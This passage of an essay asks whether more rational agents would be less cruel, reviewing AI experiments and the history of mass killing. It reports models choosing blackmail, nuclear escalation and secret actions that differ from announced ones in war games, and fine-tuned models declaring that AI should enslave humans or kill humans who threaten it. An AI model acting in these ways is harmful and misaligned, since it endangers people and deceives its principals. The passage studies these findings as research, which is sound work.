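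Jaipersaud and Creager also found that a model can have a low rate of harm without refusing to cause it. When the model had to discover the conflict by reading emails, it did less harm, but mostly because it never got as far as making a decision.

### AI models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn of the 21 games, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

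At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The opponent backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of random accidents built into the game and once because Gemini chose it.

Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools for winning. GPT-5.2 was more restrained and tried to keep its strikes away from cities. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. When a deadline meant that it would soon lose, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of those games. If its aim had been destruction for its own sake, it wouldn't have needed a deadline, so its use of nuclear weapons also looks instrumental.

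The scenarios encouraged boldness. Some presented a leader with an opportunity that might not come again, and one leader's profile described him as unpredictable. People also destroy cities in computer games without wanting to harm real ones. Still, Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same fictional crisis. Companies have released much more capable models since Payne's games, and these could behave quite differently, as the later Claude models did in the blackmail test.

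### Punishing and bargaining

AI models can also play the money games that economists use to study spite. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a game where each could contribute up to 20 tokens to a common fund. The copies could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. Models trained to reason at length before answering often contributed less. The reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average, while Llama-3.3-70B, which lacks that training, gave 18.7.

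This seems to contradict the results with clever students, but in both experiments the better reasoners may just have been better at seeing what benefited them. The students kept the same partner, so anyone who cheated soon suffered for it. The copies received new identities every round, so a selfish one could start the next round without a bad reputation.

Every AI model rewarded other players more than it punished them, whereas people playing a similar game punished more than they rewarded. When the researchers let one model, o3-mini, reason for longer, it punished more relative to how much it rewarded. That might reflect vengefulness, but punishing players who don't contribute is also a sensible way to make them contribute.

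In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), most models punished the players who had contributed the most, as some students did in Muscat and Athens. The students were often taking revenge, but the models weren't. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors instead. If larger models generally do this, the smaller ones were probably confused rather than spiteful.

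Another common experiment is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so refusing a low offer means giving up a little money to make the other player lose more. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies models refused low offers, as people do, unless the instructions told them to maximise their own gains. A person who resented the offer might find such an instruction hard to follow. One sentence can stop the models from refusing, which suggests that they are imitating how people usually play.

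*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from different companies and generations and finds that they become similarly good at competing without becoming similarly willing to cooperate. One would expect this from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

### Models that say they want to hurt people

Blackmail and nuclear strikes served a purpose in the scenarios the models were given, but Betley and colleagues (2025) produced behavior that looks more like malice. They trained a version of GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant gave people insecure computer code without warning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving a bored user dangerous advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

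Some of the threats were instrumental. When the researchers offered one model a wish, its answer was to kill humans who were dangerous to it, so that it would be safe. Other answers expressed hatred without giving a reason.

For comparison, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code, but in examples where users asked for it to teach a class on security. That model didn't become hostile. So the hostile model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would secretly sabotage a user's program, and then acted like that character in other situations.

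In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe a second explanation, which is that new training can partly erase earlier training in good behaviour. They trained models on answers to chemistry questions posted online. The lowest-rated answers made the models behave worse, and the highest-rated answers did too, though less. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to teach malice, so this result favours the second explanation. Both explanations could be true, because a model that loses its good training may fall back on imitating villains it has read about.

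Tests for malice mostly judge what a model writes. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) uses another model to score answers from 0 to 100 for "evil", which includes seeking to make humans suffer "out of malice and hatred". A high score doesn't establish that the model has this motive, because a novelist who wrote a good speech for a murderer would also get one.

There is some evidence that the change goes beyond a few nasty responses. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models describe themselves differently after the harmful training, and that their descriptions shift again after corrective training. A consistent character is more worrying than an occasional outburst because it might also guide what a model does when it can act. But a model with a consistent character could still be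 playing a role, as an actor does throughout a performance.

A model's written reasoning can't settle whether the model wants suffering for its own sake, because a stated reason may not be what produced the choice. The game required Payne's models to write down their reasons. People's stated reasons may not explain their choices either. Crockett's players said they punished mainly to deter, then paid for punishments that nobody would notice.

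We would learn more from the tests with the captured rebel than from a transcript. Researchers could give one of these hostile models a task it could complete equally well by hurting someone or by harmless means, and make the harmless means slightly easier. If it still chose to hurt someone, they could tell it that the victim felt nothing and see whether it stopped. Even then, a model playing a sadist very well would make the same choices as a real sadist, so it would do the same damage if it had the power.

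## What does past cruelty predict about more rational agents?

Researchers can test an AI model in the same scenario a thousand times, but the only evidence we have about people with great power is history, and much of it is terrible. How well this history predicts the behavior of later agents depends on why people were cruel. An optimist may expect later agents to be less cruel because they will be less ignorant, frightened or confused than past tyrants, but that may remove only some of the motives for cruelty.

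### MacAskill's asymmetry

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people often do good for its own sake but very rarely do harm for its own sake. Most bad outcomes are side effects of people pursuing something else. As people grow richer and more capable, he expects them to spend more on making the world better, while hardly anyone will try to make it as bad as possible. That makes an extremely good future much easier to explain than the worst possible one, since people might bring it about simply because they want it.

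This doesn't settle whether the future will be good on balance, because MacAskill also thinks the worst world would be much worse than the best would be good. If the worst were ten times as bad as the best is good, and these were the only two possibilities, the best would have to be more than ten times as likely for the expected value to be positive. He concludes that "the greater likelihood of eutopia is the bigger consideration", with "eutopia" meaning a nearly ideal future. But he doesn't expect us to get close to one. According to Forethought, he used to put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

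MacAskill discussed the book in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2022). *Is the future good in expectation?*, a response to the interview, calls the asymmetry unpersuasive. One reader defended a more optimistic view, that people as selfish as today's but smarter would trade more and so benefit one another more. The reader conceded, however, that they might simply want factory-farmed meat, with the torture of animals as a by-product.

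The asymmetry is a good reason to expect little sadism or general spite. It is less reassuring about indifference and threats, because neither requires anyone to want suffering for its own sake.

Retribution is a harder case for MacAskill. Someone who builds a prison to inflict endless pain because he thinks justice requires it believes he is pursuing the good for its own sake, which puts him on the hopeful side of MacAskill's asymmetry. Such people may not be rare, if even half of the respondents who consistently endorsed creating a hell in the survey by Althaus and colleagues meant it.

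### The worst killings since 1800

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues also examine what drove past atrocities. They define fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. They list 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800, with more than 100,000 deaths in each and 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 68 per cent of these deaths, and they judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of them. The exceptions are Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

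They then sorted the larger episodes, which killed 253 million people in total, by the killers' motives. Fanatical actors were responsible for 69 per cent of the deaths, non-fanatical actors for 16 per cent, and actors in neither group for about 15 per cent.

The researchers say that they aren't historians and that many of these judgments are debatable, such as counting the Second World War as three atrocities. If they had adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the top ten, and fanaticism would have driven seven of the ten instead of eight. Changes like these don't undermine the main finding, because the Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion in China and the regimes of Stalin and Mao together killed more than 100 million people.

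Their exclusions matter more. They left out deaths they thought nobody intended, including about 30 million in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. Adding just these deaths would reduce the fanatical share to about 56 per cent, or to about 66 per cent if Mao's famine counted as the work of fanatics. They also left out factory farming, although they call it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. Indifference causes much of its harm in these ways, so the classification can't show that fanaticism causes more suffering than indifference does.

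### Why count only intended harm?

Althaus and colleagues focus on intentional deaths because they want to predict the distant future. Technology has already prevented many deaths that hardly anyone wanted, such as those from hunger and disease. As people gain more control over the world, what happens should depend less on accidents and more on what powerful people want, so a massacre that someone ordered is better evidence about the future than a famine that nobody wanted.

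This works only if people use their new control to remove the side effects. A reader of an earlier essay, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, pointed out that factory farming made meat cheaper but morally worse, and saw no general tendency for technology to make people more moral. The essay's author agreed about technology, but replied that altruists can at least trade with selfish people. It would be much harder to make such a deal with someone who positively values suffering. That is a good reason to fear fanatics more than equally powerful egoists, though there may be far more egoists.

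Intending a death also differs from wanting it for its own sake. An officer who shoots villagers to cut off the rebels' food intends to kill them, but he has no reason to continue once the rebels surrender. A count of intended deaths combines killings like his with killings by people who wanted the victims dead even if it served no other purpose.

Leader Maynard's *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) suggests that many killers resembled the officer. He argues that the organisers of mass killing usually rely on familiar ideas about war, crime and security, taken to an extreme, and that extraordinary hatreds or utopian dreams are not the main cause. The organisers believe that a group of civilians is dangerous and guilty, and that there is no alternative to killing them. Sadism explains little of this, and the armies and secret police that recruit the killers sometimes try hard to keep sadists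 out.

Other scholars treat mass killing as a brutal but rational strategy for winning wars or holding on to power. Leader Maynard replies that leaders without hardline beliefs almost always choose something less extreme in a crisis. Mass killing also often backfires. When Guatemala's army massacred Maya communities during its war against left-wing guerrillas, many Maya joined the guerrillas. If Leader Maynard is right, false beliefs about danger cause much of the killing, which gives some hope that better-informed leaders would do less of it.

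A reader of the atrocity study raised a different objection, that ideology is often secondary to conquest and the struggle for power, which would harm just as many people without it. The reader argued that removing fanaticism would have stopped Hitler but not Genghis Khan, who just wanted an empire. An appendix to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* answers that Genghis Khan believed Heaven had given him a right to world power and treated anyone who denied it as an enemy. The reader found this answer weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions.

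The Mongols are a difficult case for the view that more rational agents would be less cruel. They often spared cities that surrendered and massacred those that resisted, which gave other cities a strong reason to surrender. Because the massacres were useful in this way, better information might have changed Genghis Khan's conduct very little.

### Would cruel people choose to change?

Suppose future agents could change their own motives by taking a pill. If Bostrom is right that agents tend to protect their present goals, a sadist would refuse a pill that made him kind, just as a kind nurse would refuse one that made her enjoy her patients' pain.

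The argument assumes that the sadist has no stronger wish to be different. Althaus and colleagues think that many people with cruel traits know they have them and would rather not. Such people might gladly take the pill, while others who see empathy as a weakness would refuse it.

They suggest that fanatics are more likely than sadists to stand by their motives, even though a fanatic's cruelty depends on beliefs that evidence could refute and a sadist's may not. A sadist may be ashamed of himself and want help, while a fanatic may treat the evidence as a temptation to resist.

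Some writers have proposed that a powerful AI should do what its user would want if he knew more, thought longer and were more the person he wished to be. Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would make a fanatic safer, because he may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt. They imagine a theocratic ruler who has thousands of people tortured and executed, then gains control of such an AI. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. If it judged by how he had lived, it might conclude that he would not want to be told this.

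One suggested way to get a fanatic to listen is to tell him that if he is right, learning more can only vindicate him. This might persuade a sincere believer, though people with strong convictions are good at explaining away whatever they hear.

Beliefs that seem beyond question sometimes change. In 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. Forethought gives these as examples of how outside pressure shapes moral views. A ruler with unlimited power would face no such pressure, which should worry anyone who is counting on reflection to change that ruler's views.

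### When would reflection bring people together?

Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether most powerful people would eventually agree on what is good and want to bring it about. If so, even a world dictator might do well, since he would work out what was best and do it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts believed this.

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. Some people want to do whatever is best, and would change course if reflection convinced them that something else was better. Others want a particular thing, such as the triumph of their faith, and happen to believe that it is best. They may still want it after admitting that they were wrong about what is best.

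Even people of the first kind might not agree. Nearly everyone now values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once people have plenty of both. People also have reasons to conform. Few have thought very hard about ethics, and their views could diverge if they did, just as two walkers who leave the same spot must be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

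Past moral progress is also weak evidence that people will come to agree. Many of the groups that won better treatment did so by protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and engineers might one day design digital minds that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could settle questions of fact and point out errors that people would recognise at once. That alone might end a good deal of cruelty, such as persecution for imaginary conspiracies. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think people who start with different values, or trust different ways of reflecting, could still reach different conclusions without making any mistake.

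Their doubts are about agreement on a nearly ideal future, which is much harder to reach than agreement against cruelty. Two people can disagree about whether a perfect life would contain more pleasure or more achievement and still both oppose torture. But agreement against cruelty would have to include almost everyone with power. If one ruler in a hundred wastes his share of the universe, the other 99 shares can still be wonderful, but if he fills it with torture, the result could be worse than anything in history.

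### Do secure rulers become kinder?

Perhaps rulers are cruel mostly because they are afraid. A dictator who could never lose power would have no rivals to frighten and unlimited time to learn about the people he ruled. Being kind to them would require almost no sacrifice. Even *Is the future good in expectation?*, which rejects MacAskill's asymmetry, accepts that altruism comes more easily to people whose own needs are met.

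The Indian emperor Ashoka may be the best example. In the third century BC he conquered Kalinga in a war in which, by his own account, 100,000 people died. He then had inscriptions carved that expressed his remorse and urged kindness to people and animals. But the inscriptions show only how he described himself, and in one of them he reminds the forest peoples that he can still punish them. Stalin is a discouraging example. He was probably never more secure than after his victory in 1945, yet his camps and labour colonies held more prisoners around 1950 than ever before.

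Neither man was completely safe from rivals, so we don't know what complete safety would do. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who sees no reason to assume that a head of state with very bad values would become nice once rich, powerful or even superhuman.

Complete power also lets a ruler satisfy even his weak wishes with little sacrifice, including the cruel ones. Suppose he cares slightly about strangers and would slightly like his old enemies to suffer. He could give the strangers wonderful lives and torture the enemies forever without giving up anything he wanted for himself. Neither wish would restrain the other, because they concern different people. Safety might therefore end cruelty from fear, and a little kindness might end cruelty from convenience, but neither would stop a ruler who wanted revenge.

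### Who gets power?

MacAskill's asymmetry is about how many people want bad things, but the future may depend on how many *powerful* people want them. If one person in a hundred would use absolute power cruelly, and each such person were ten times as likely as anyone else to get it, about 9 per cent of absolute rulers would be cruel. If they were fifty times as likely to get it, about a third would be.

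Althaus and colleagues give several reasons to expect a difference like this. Fanatics are more willing to attempt a coup, to die for their cause and to use terror, and most of those who came to power, including Lenin and Mao, did so by force. But they are also at a serious disadvantage because they quarrel with possible allies and make bad decisions. The Islamic State, for example, used resources to hold the unimportant town of Dabiq because of a prophecy. The researchers count only three authoritarian states as clearly under fanatical rule (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), with about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output.

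Struggles for power reward some kinds of rationality more than others. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were very skilled at political manoeuvring, and the Soviet Union allowed enough clear thinking about weapons to build a nuclear bomb. But a revolutionary who stops to ask whether the revolution is worth the killing may lose to one who doesn't. So the winners may be excellent at achieving their goals but not in the habit of questioning them.

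Elections and courts can change who wins. In the atrocity study, democracies were responsible for less than 3 per cent of the deaths, although few democracies existed for much of the period.

### Reconsidering the Great Terror

In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police shot about 700,000 people, many of whom had confessed under torture to treason they hadn't committed. Althaus and colleagues attribute Stalin's killings to fanaticism. Even the reader who blamed most wars on the struggle for power made an exception for this purge, calling it "utterly useless and self-destructive". But several motives kept the purge going, so we can't conclude that a more rational Stalin would never have begun it, or that it is poor evidence about more rational rulers.

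One of Stalin's motives was probably fear of a fifth column, people who would secretly help an invader. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk thinks Stalin wanted to eliminate such people before the coming war. Nearly all the victims were innocent of any plot, and according to Leader Maynard, the purge of the army left it desperately weak when Germany invaded. A better-informed Stalin with the same aim would have spared most of those officers, so we can discount a large part of the killing as evidence about more rational agents. But he would also have been better at finding the people who did oppose him.

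Stalin's use of torture is harder to discount. Torture was very effective for getting confessions, though very unreliable for discovering the truth. If Stalin believed in the conspiracies, better evidence would have removed his reason for torturing people. If he only wanted an excuse to destroy possible rivals, torture gave him one, and he would have stopped only if he had found an easier way to get it, such as forging confessions.

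Some officials asked for larger quotas to look loyal. Their part in the cruelty should also count almost fully as evidence about more rational agents, because cleverer officials would have been in the same danger.

Hatred was probably involved too. At a dinner in November 1937, Stalin proposed a toast to the destruction of all enemies, "themselves and their kin". Someone who wanted only the guilty to suffer would have spared the relatives, so retribution wasn't his only motive. He may have feared that the relatives would take revenge, or he may have hated whole families. More accurate information could have reduced the fear, but might not have affected the hatred.

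All these motives did more harm because the people acting on them were indifferent to the innocent. Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police, reportedly said that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape. A ruler who thinks like that won't put much effort into distinguishing spies from innocent people. If new technology let him do so effortlessly, he might spare the ten, but only because harming them no longer served his purposes.

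Some of the people responsible might not have accepted better evidence. Vyacheslav Molotov, who signed hundreds of Stalin's death lists, lived until 1986, long after the Soviet government had admitted that many of the victims were innocent. Stalin's police had also arrested Molotov's wife. In old age he still told the writer Felix Chuev that the terror had been necessary because it ensured there was no fifth column during the war. In fact, hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens had served the Germans.
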